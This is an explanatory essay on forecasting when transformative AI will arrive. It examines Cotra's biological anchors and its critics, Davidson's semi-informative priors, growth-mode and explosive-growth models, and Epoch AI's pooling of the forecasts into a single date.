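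With the full distributions for all the anchors, the model gave a 10% chance that someone could afford the compute for TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100 (Alexander, 2022, *Biological Anchors*). These are not the chances that TAI would exist by those dates. The median is later than 2044 because the long-horizon and evolution anchors need much more compute. Cotra's own median for TAI, taking everything into account, was about 2050.

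### Does the brain say anything about AI?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is no guide to the amount an AI will need. He held that the amount an AI will need depends on its algorithms, and that nobody in 2021 knew which algorithms would lead to AGI.

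In an imaginary conversation in the essay, Yudkowsky asks how Open Philanthropy's method would have worked years earlier, before anyone expected AI to involve deep networks and huge training runs. His fictional Open Philanthropy calls that period "quaint and archaic" and says researchers have now found the paradigm that will probably lead to AGI. Yudkowsky thought people at any time could have said the same and been wrong.

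Yudkowsky also believed AGI would probably arrive sooner than the model forecast, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones. He gave few dates of his own, but he had made a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would end the world by 2030.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the argument did not depend on modern deep learning being the method that succeeds. Cotra had written that her analysis could give a useful median even if TAI was developed very differently. Karnofsky thought developers would almost certainly not build TAI by the brute-force trial and error that the model assumes. He thought this method might work if nobody found a better one, and expected strong incentives and several decades of effort to remove any other bottlenecks.

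This reply answers the charge that Cotra had simply assumed deep learning would win, but it doesn't settle whether the model's date is too early or too late. If brute force is the fallback, a method that needs less compute can only make TAI arrive earlier. The date is then a fair median only if the chance of finding such a method roughly balances the chance that the compute the model treats as sufficient will turn out not to be, and nothing known in 2021 showed that it did.

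In his review, Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments most persuasive: that biology might be the wrong place to look, and that unpredictable paradigm shifts were more realistic than gradual improvement. AI had already moved from hand-written logical rules to chess programs that search through possible moves, then to methods that learn from large datasets, and then to deep learning. But Alexander thought these arguments mostly made the model's answer more uncertain, and that saying its dates were too late was a further, stronger claim.

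Another objection, made in 2022, was that the evolution anchor counted only the computation needed to simulate animals' brains, which Cotra put at 10⁴¹ operations. A computer repeating evolution would also have to simulate the world the animals evolved in, including food, weather and other animals.

One reply was that ten billion human-sized creatures could each have a graphics card that performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. The total, 5 × 10²⁴ operations a second, is close to the anchor's rate of brain computation if 10⁴¹ operations are spread over 500 million years. Adding the environment would then only about double the anchor, a small change on this scale. But the reply leaves out the worms' surroundings, although worms account for nearly all the brain computation in the anchor. The computation needed to simulate environments may also fall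 more slowly than the computation needed for learning algorithms, in which case the anchor should fall more slowly than Cotra assumed.

The objection has little effect on the median, since the evolution anchor had little weight. It matters more to people who treat the anchor as an upper limit on the compute TAI could require. They must also assume that the search would cover a set of designs that includes a general intelligence, and nobody knows how to specify such a set.

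### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. One reason was that she was now using a more specific and somewhat lower threshold, AI that could automate most scientific research, including AI research. She expected such systems to lead quickly to larger effects.

She had also come to think that short-horizon training was more likely to be enough. In 2020 she had suspected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills from very little experience, as people do, and that acquiring this ability might require training over long horizons. By 2022 she thought a transformative model might not need this ability. She therefore thought it more likely that developers could reach TAI simply by scaling up models like GPT-3. Deep learning had also continued to improve, surprisingly fast in some cases, and she had seen no strong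 evidence that progress would stop.

Another reason was a feedback loop that her original model had left out. Useful AI systems would attract investment and help researchers before anyone reached TAI, so spending could grow and algorithms could improve faster than they had in the past.

Finally, she corrected her estimate of hardware prices. She had based it on a chip that Nvidia's A100 outperformed by a factor of two to three, and on rental prices two to three times higher than large companies paid. She had also assumed that training used a third of a chip's capacity, when about half had become normal. These corrections raised her 2025 figure from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. In the medium-horizon calculation, the new figure alone moves the date from about 2044 to 2040. However, she now considered a $1 billion training run by 2025 less likely, which favors a later date.

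Most of these reasons concern how much compute TAI would require, which is the part of the model nobody can measure. Kokotajlo later said he had put his own estimates into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. When a critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition came first and the parameters afterwards, he replied that working with the model had changed his intuition, but agreed that people tend to adjust models to fit what they already believe. The spreadsheet is useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about, but its output is little more reliable than the judgments that go into it.

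### What the XPT forecasters would have put in

Some XPT questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs to compare. The table uses figures from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and its XPT column gives the superforecasters' median forecasts or the rates they imply.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (2022 revision) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
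| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(Cotra's spending doubles every two years until 2040 and more slowly afterwards, which explains the 2.5 years here.)

With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, the model gives a 20% chance that the compute for TAI will be affordable by 2050, compared with 46% with Cotra's inputs. The implied median for TAI moves from 2050 to about 2090. Even the most aggressive XPT inputs give only a 32% chance by 2050 and a median of about 2065, while the most conservative give a median beyond 2100. Growth in spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input.

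Cotra estimated spending by asking how much a company would be willing to pay for a transformative system and working backwards, while many superforecasters started from the cost of recent training runs and added a modest increase. The superforecasters' hardware question was about retail prices, which explains much of the initial difference. Some also unknowingly used outdated data and predicted future prices above current ones. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but their question covered only image recognition, where she also expected faster progress than on TAI.

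The superforecasters probably would not have accepted the model. Their inputs imply a 35% chance of affordable compute by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave TAI only a 3.8% chance by then. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition of TAI, which required the faster growth to have actually happened. They may also have doubted that compute would be enough.

In 2023, Hadshar checked some of the forecasts against estimates from Epoch AI. Compute was already cheaper than either Cotra or the superforecasters had predicted for 2024 or 2025, although Cotra's revised figure was closer. The largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, even though they made their forecasts two years after Cotra and for an earlier date.

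### Which inputs were right

Cotra's original figures for 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, imply a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is remarkably close for a forecast made five years earlier, but it was probably partly luck, because two errors offset each other. A dollar bought about ten times as much compute as she had assumed in 2020, and she probably overestimated spending, since a run of that size should have cost well under $1 billion.

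Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared the growth rates instead. He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra was fairly close on how fast spending would grow and hardware prices would fall. She did not account for training runs getting longer, which added somewhat to the growth of compute. Her big error was in algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200% a year, which means it tripled annually.

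Cotra's inputs, multiplied together, implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data implied 10.7-fold. After five years, the faster rate yields more than 200 times as much effective compute as the slower one. When Crox put Epoch AI's newer numbers into Davidson's model, the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers about her estimate of algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted early on that she had put most of her effort into the compute requirement and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. Her main source on algorithms was an OpenAI study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can work directly on an image recognition score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards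 TAI. Alexander blames the choice of AlexNet, an easy target on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu had shown in 2022 how much such estimates depend on the target.

He also says correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That is true only if the correction also removes Cotra's limit on total algorithmic improvement. In the medium-horizon calculation, algorithms that improve threefold a year reach the 1,000-fold limit in 2026, and the date stays at 2044 because the remaining gains still have to come from spending and hardware. Without the limit, the date moves to about 2032. The assumed limit on algorithmic improvement was therefore as important to the forecast as the assumed slow rate.

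It is less certain whether Cotra was wrong about algorithms in the sense that matters to her model. The threefold figure comes from progress on tasks that researchers can measure, and she assumed slower progress for TAI because they cannot measure it in the same way. If improvements in predicting text carry over only partly to running a laboratory or a company, her rate could still be closer to the truth than it now appears.

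The anchors themselves are even harder to score. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. That is about twenty times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet the world economy is not growing at 20% a year, so the low end of Cotra's range looks less plausible than it did. Grok 4's total is still far below the other five medians. If training compute, measured in the same way, grows 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the medium-horizon median in about 2030, but that would require a training run about 600 times as large as Grok 4's.

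Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor can also be ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take an hour, yet nobody has built AGI. He relies on measurements by METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. But METR measures the length of tasks, whereas Cotra's horizon was the length of experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now work for hours, which is evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than she expected in 2020.

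David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's retrospective, raised a different problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how far machines would fall short of the brain by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model treats the result as a requirement for 2020 and reduces it every year afterward. If Cotra had made the same estimate in 2000 and halved it every two years, the medium-horizon requirement would have been 1,000 times lower by 2020. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

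Alexander partly agrees with Yudkowsky's objections. He sees no new paradigm and thinks progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and measurable improvements in efficiency, as Cotra expected, but he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect dates earlier than 2050. Critics of the retrospective answered that models that reason at length before answering are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5, for instance, improved on GPT-4 with a much smaller increase in training compute than between earlier generations. One reply was that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace growth in training compute for long.

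By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had identified a more general fault. Cotra used single values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic improvement, so her model's range of dates reflected uncertainty about the anchors but not about these rates. He thought this made the model overconfident, and he expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. With distributions for the rates, the model would probably have given more than an 8% chance of affordable compute by 2030.

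## Models based on base rates and economic history

Cotra's model depends on guesses about how much compute general intelligence requires, which nobody can measure. Other forecasters avoided that question by using almost no information about how AI works. They asked how long ambitious research projects usually take, or how often the world economy's growth rate has changed. Most of their models gave much later dates than hers.

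### Laplace's rule and the first trial

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much compute they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

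He started with a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If all you know is that it has risen on each of N days, the rule gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2). The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

For AI, each year of research is a trial, and by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of another failure in 2021 is 65/66. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

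Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

His solution was to let the forecaster choose p, the probability that the first trial succeeds. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

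1/(1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. Davidson preferred about 1/300, which falls to 1/364 after 64 failures. The chance of failure in all of the next 16 years is then 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379. That leaves 16/379, or about 4%, for AGI by 2036.

The 64 failures have little effect on this result. Ignoring them and keeping the chance at 1/300 each year would give 5.2% instead of 4.2%. Anyone who thought the problem was hard from the start would have expected decades without success, so those decades are weak evidence that it is even harder. Davidson concluded that a probability much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, formed before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

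### Where the judgment enters

When p is 1/300, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years. Choosing p therefore amounts to guessing how long AGI would take. The table shows how much the results depend on this guess.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years of research | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
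| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000, so one could argue that earlier failures to build AGI should not count. This argument matters only to people who expected AGI to be fairly easy, because they learn the most from the failures.

The start date could arguably be much earlier, since people have tried to automate their work for as long as societies have existed. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson gave early years less weight. Under his three weightings, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count for only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance is about 3%.

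Davidson used four comparisons to choose p:

- **Technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to build.** His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that he had listed only successes, he got a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- **Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** If there are about ten, and fewer than one is likely to arrive in a decade, p should be below 1/100.
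- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming that history contains two, he put the upper limit at 1/130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solve an open one with a probability of about 1/170 a year.

He called all four arguments weak. The conjectures have the best data, but solving one is not much like building AGI. The first comparison is the most relevant, but it relies on a short list of successes. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and thought reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

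A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the method, objected that AGI research has no clear "first trial" and that assigning a probability to one is useless. Davidson defended the trials as only a convenient way to describe how much total effort AGI might take. He tested this with versions of the model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because early success became less likely and later success more likely. The exact form of the model therefore matters fairly little, though all these tests assume the same 25%, which is still a judgment.

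### Counting research or compute instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years.

To choose p for this version, he assumed that his estimate for calendar years suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research had grown at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. At that rate, each year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years and the next 16 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures, which lower the probability, and future trials, which raise it, but at these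 values the future trials have the larger effect.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Davidson's middle assumption was that five doublings of compute equalled one doubling of total research. This gave 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. He averaged these results with others based partly on Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, which raised the central estimate to 15%. He admitted that using the anchors departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise.

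| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate with a start around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI before 2020 seem likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For 2036, his cautious settings gave 1% and his aggressive settings gave 18%.

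### Growth modes

Another way to use history is to look for past events as large as the arrival of transformative AI would be. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and the growth rate rose about a hundredfold from one period to the next.

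World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If a new mode of economic growth were a hundred times faster, output would double about every ten weeks. Hanson thought the pattern of past growth "weakly suggests" that a new mode could begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI* turned this idea into a probability distribution for when the next change will come, measured in doublings of output instead of years. The hunting era lasted about 8.9 doublings and the farming era about 7.5, while the industrial era has already lasted at least ten.

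If a mode has the same chance of ending during every doubling and lasts 8.2 doublings on average, the ten doublings so far make no difference to how much longer the current mode will last. There is then an even chance of a change within the next 5.7 doublings, or a little over a century at 19 years each. The Metaculus model instead used a Pareto distribution, which allows for a few extremely long modes. Under this assumption, the industrial mode's unusual length suggests that it may be one of them, so the expected wait is much longer. In Epoch AI's summary, the model gives a 21% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and its 90th percentile is more than a thousand years away.

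Two completed modes are too few to show which distribution is right, or even that the changes had a common cause. The model also doesn't cover what would start the next mode. Epoch AI notes that to get a date for AI from the model, a forecaster has to add a separate estimate of the chance that AI will cause the change or soon follow it. Hanson's pattern is useful mainly as evidence against the claim that growth has always been steady and a large acceleration would be unprecedented.

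### An economy that accelerates towards infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, described the same history as one continuous acceleration. In the simplest form of his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

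With an exponent of 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. If the doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years, the next would take 13, the one after that 9, and then 6. These periods shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into the 41 years after 2019, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model also includes random shocks, which could prevent this, but it gave a median date of 2047 for the explosion and a chance of only about 10⁻⁶⁹ that it would never happen.

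Economists have an explanation for this kind of acceleration. A larger economy can support more people, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once. The ideas then make the economy even larger.

The model fits recent history less well. The simple formula requires output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 if it is to become infinite in 2047, but output has doubled since 2000, which implies average growth of 3.7%. American output per person has grown at a fairly constant rate since 1820. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* and again in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson attributed the difference to changes in birth rates. Once richer societies stopped having more children, extra output no longer produced extra people, and the feedback loop broke. AI that could replace human workers and researchers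 might restore the loop, because output can pay for more computers.

This makes Roodman's result relevant to AI, but it also makes his date depend on the loop working again. He did not take the infinity literally, but suggested that output might still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something it depended on, such as natural resources. Epoch AI left his work out of its comparison of timelines because the work contains no explicit AI forecast.

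An older forecast of this type has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to 2,000 years of population figures and calculated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's shorter account of his work, pointed out that a similar population model from 1993 had matched the distant past well but not the last couple of centuries, and thought this would naturally happen to models based on early growth.

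Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. For example, an index that starts at 100 and gains two points a year grows 2% at first, but 1% once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. For the distant past, Philippon's model allows the yearly gain to change between periods. His results therefore count against extrapolating a smooth acceleration, but they do not rule out another sudden change of pace.

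### Counting insights

A simpler model treats AI research as a list of discoveries. According to Epoch AI, it fits a straight line to the running total, since 1945, of discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a 1990s design for networks that process sequences. It combines this trend with a probability distribution for the share of the necessary discoveries already made.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers have made 60 such discoveries in 75 years. At that rate, the remaining discoveries would take another 50 years if AGI needs 100 in total, or another 300 years if it needs 300. The total is unknown and could be very large, so the model gives only a 15% chance of AGI by 2100 and a median arrival date beyond 3000.

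The straight line is also doubtful, because discoveries may slow down if researchers have already found the easy ones, or speed up as more people and better tools become available. Among the explicit models, Epoch AI's staff gave this one 3% of the weight, Davidson's 28% and Cotra's 50%. Even a small weight on such a model can make the pooled date later, because so much of the model's probability lies centuries ahead.

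### Is it reasonable to ignore current AI?

The main objection to all these models is that they leave out the most relevant evidence. Between 2021 and 2025, AI systems learned to hold conversations, write working programs and solve Olympiad problems. Davidson's calendar-year version counts those years as five more failures, just as it would if research had stalled, because the isolated person in his thought experiment would not hear about advances such as ChatGPT.

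Davidson accepted that for some people this is the most important evidence available. He also said the method is a poor choice when people can measure their progress towards a goal and how fast they are making it, as engineers can with the number of transistors on a chip. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can measure the distance to AGI. Cotra tried to measure it with compute, but researchers who think AGI needs unknown breakthroughs have more reason to rely on base rates.

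Davidson argues that the model provides a starting point, which a forecaster should then adjust. The model also shows how strong other evidence must be to justify a different forecast. Cotra's 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 means odds of 35 to 65, while Davidson's 8% means odds of 8 to 92. If we ignore the difference between their definitions, moving from 8% to 35% requires evidence about six times as likely in a world where such AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. Rapid progress on many different tasks could plausibly be evidence that strong.

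But how strong the evidence must be depends on the starting probability, which is also uncertain. With Davidson's cautious estimate of 1%, the evidence would have to be more than 50 times as likely, and with his aggressive estimate of 18%, only about two and a half times. The model is therefore more useful for showing a disagreement about how hard AGI looked in 1956 than for settling it.

### Updating and scoring the forecast

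In the calendar-year version of Davidson's model with p = 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls by 1/379 with each year that passes without AGI. It was 16/379, or about 4.2%, at the end of 2020 and 11/379, or 2.9%, at the end of 2025. It fell almost entirely because the deadline was closer. The probability of AGI in the next 16 years was still about 4.2% at the end of 2025.

Davidson calculated in 2021 that his combined estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 should fall further, from 8.0% to 4.6%, if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. He suggested that readers who were already confident that AGI was more than five years away should use the lower figure immediately.

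Updating the compute version takes more than changing the date, because compute grew much faster than its cautious forecast assumed. In that forecast, the largest training run grew about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Epoch AI estimates that by July 2025, Grok 4 had used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3. Most of the trials that Davidson had spread over 16 years therefore took place in five, without producing AGI. Under his middle assumptions, another 1,700-fold increase by 2036 would add a further chance of AGI of about 6%.

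None of this shows whether the model is accurate. Davidson's two combined figures imply that he gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025. It did not arrive, but even forecasters who expected AGI much earlier than he did had thought it unlikely by then, so the result doesn't help distinguish good methods from bad ones.

What happens by the end of 2030 will be slightly more informative. Epoch AI's comparison lists a probability of 6% by then for Davidson's model and 29% for Metaculus. If both were forecasting the same event, its arrival by that date would favour Metaculus by about five to one. Otherwise, the evidence would favour Davidson's model by only about 1.3 to one.

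A proper test would apply the method to many technologies. Davidson proposed collecting the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how often they arrived when the formula predicted. He had not done this when he published the model. Such a test could show whether p values chosen this way are generally well calibrated, although a forecaster would still have to decide how much AGI resembles the inventions on the list.

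## Combining the forecasts into one date

At the end of 2022, anyone who wanted a single date for transformative AI had to decide how much to trust models and forecasters whose medians were decades or even centuries apart. Epoch AI tried to do this explicitly in a review published in early 2023. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be essentially right, and weighted five forecasts made without an explicit model by how likely they thought each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this subject.

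| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Growth modes | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Count of insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole-brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
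| *Models pooled* | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **Judgment** | | | | | |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | – | – | 73% | – | not used |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
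| *Judgment pooled* | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

These forecasts concern different events, from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the survey to a difficult Turing test for Samotsvety.

Many of the figures are also Epoch AI's own estimates. It fitted a gamma curve to whatever a forecaster had published and read the missing values off the curve. Karnofsky had given transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to only the last two figures, and the curve gives 24% by 2030. That 24% is therefore poor evidence of what Karnofsky expected in the 2020s, and Epoch AI warned that the curve probably missed important parts of his view.

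### The Samotsvety forecast that changed

The Samotsvety row that Epoch AI used dates from January 2023. In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) had combined the answers of 11 members into a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers for the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. Epoch AI then asked for an update, and eight members met on 21 January. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

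In four months, Samotsvety's AGI forecast had gone from a one-in-three chance by late 2042 to roughly an even chance by about the same date. The group attributed the change to more time to think, experience with the newest AI systems, and less reliance on base rates. Members had begun to imagine progress year by year and ask what might interrupt it. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan.

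The definition of AGI had also changed. In September it meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and in January it meant passing the Turing test. A system might pass the test before it could replace every worker, so the new definition may explain part of the change in the forecast.

Epoch AI's curves also raised the January probability of AGI by 2100 from 81% to 89%. Two of the eight members thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that a catastrophe would prevent anyone from ever building AGI, a possibility that a gamma curve cannot represent.

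### Whole-brain emulation

One model in the table is about a different route to general intelligence, which is to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Cheap emulated people could do any intellectual work, so the technology would be transformative.

In the model, the first emulation requires four things: enough computing power, a project able to pay for it, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working emulation. The modeller assigned a probability distribution to the date each would be available, based partly on past trends and partly on judgment. A computer then drew a date for each from these distributions many times, and each time took the latest of the four as the date of the first emulation.

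The combined date is late because it depends on the slowest requirement. Suppose each of the four has an 84% chance of being met by 2064. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. But they probably aren't independent, since better scans, for instance, would also speed up neuroscience. If all four advanced or stalled together, the chance would be closer to 84%.

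Epoch AI suggests treating the brain emulation model's result as an upper limit on when transformative AI arrives if machine learning fails or proves very slow. Even that is doubtful, because success in machine learning would remove much of the commercial reason to emulate brains. The staff gave the model little weight because current AI progress has little to do with emulation and the model's projections of computing power had not held up.

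### Two ways to pool probabilities

Epoch AI pooled the models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅

Here p₁ is the first model's probability and w₁ is its weight. Because the models make rival assumptions, each model's weight should be the probability that its assumptions are right. If there is a 50% chance that Cotra's assumptions are right, her model should get a weight of 0.5.

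For the judgment-based forecasts, Epoch AI used the weighted geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% is odds of 1.5. The rule raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight and multiplies the results:

pooled odds = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × … × (p₅/(1 − p₅))^w₅

The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. With equal weights, forecasts of 50% and 1% average to 25.5%. Their odds are 1 and 1/99, which have a geometric mean of about 0.1, or a probability of about 9%. If the forecasts come from two rival models, only one of which can be right, 25.5% makes more sense. If they come from two people who have each considered everything they know, the one who says 1% presumably has strong evidence, and 9% may be better. The odds rule is risky because a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

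The choice makes no visible difference to the judgment-based forecasts for 2050. With the survey first, then Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky, the weighted average is

0.08 × 40% + 0.23 × 63% + 0.40 × 60% + 0.17 × 60% + 0.12 × 44% = 57%

The corresponding odds are 0.67, 1.70, 1.50, 1.50 and 0.79. Their weighted geometric mean is 1.34, which is also 57%.

For the models, the average for 2050 is

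0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% = 29%

The odds are 0.89, 0.12, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.33. Their weighted geometric mean is 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 24%. Epoch AI published a figure of 27%, although the averaging rule it used gives 29% here. The two figures probably differ because Epoch AI averaged the fitted curves, which do not pass exactly through the percentages in the table.

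The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the judgment pool at the end of 2022. Samotsvety's September figures, 32% by 2042 and 73% by 2100, suggest about 40% by 2050. Replacing the 60% with 40% lowers the pooled probability for 2050 from 57% to 49%, which would move the pooled median from 2045 to about 2050.

Averaging the models also ignores the possibility that all five are wrong, because Epoch AI scaled each person's weights to add up to one. And the models are not mutually exclusive. For example, Hanson's growth modes and Cotra's estimates of compute could both be roughly right.

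### Why the two medians were 44 years apart

Three of the models, with 47% of the weight, rely on base rates or a count of past discoveries. Each gives only a 15% to 21% chance by 2100, so together they add about 9 percentage points to the pooled probability for that year. The median is the date when the pooled probability reaches 50%, so the other two models, with 53% of the weight, have to add the remaining 41 points. This requires an average probability of about 77% from those two models, and Cotra's model does not reach that level until close to 2100.

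The model pool's median of 2089 falls between one model centred on the 2050s and three with most of their probability after 2100, and is not especially likely under any of them. Epoch AI suggests that the later dates correspond to futures in which AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody yet foresees.

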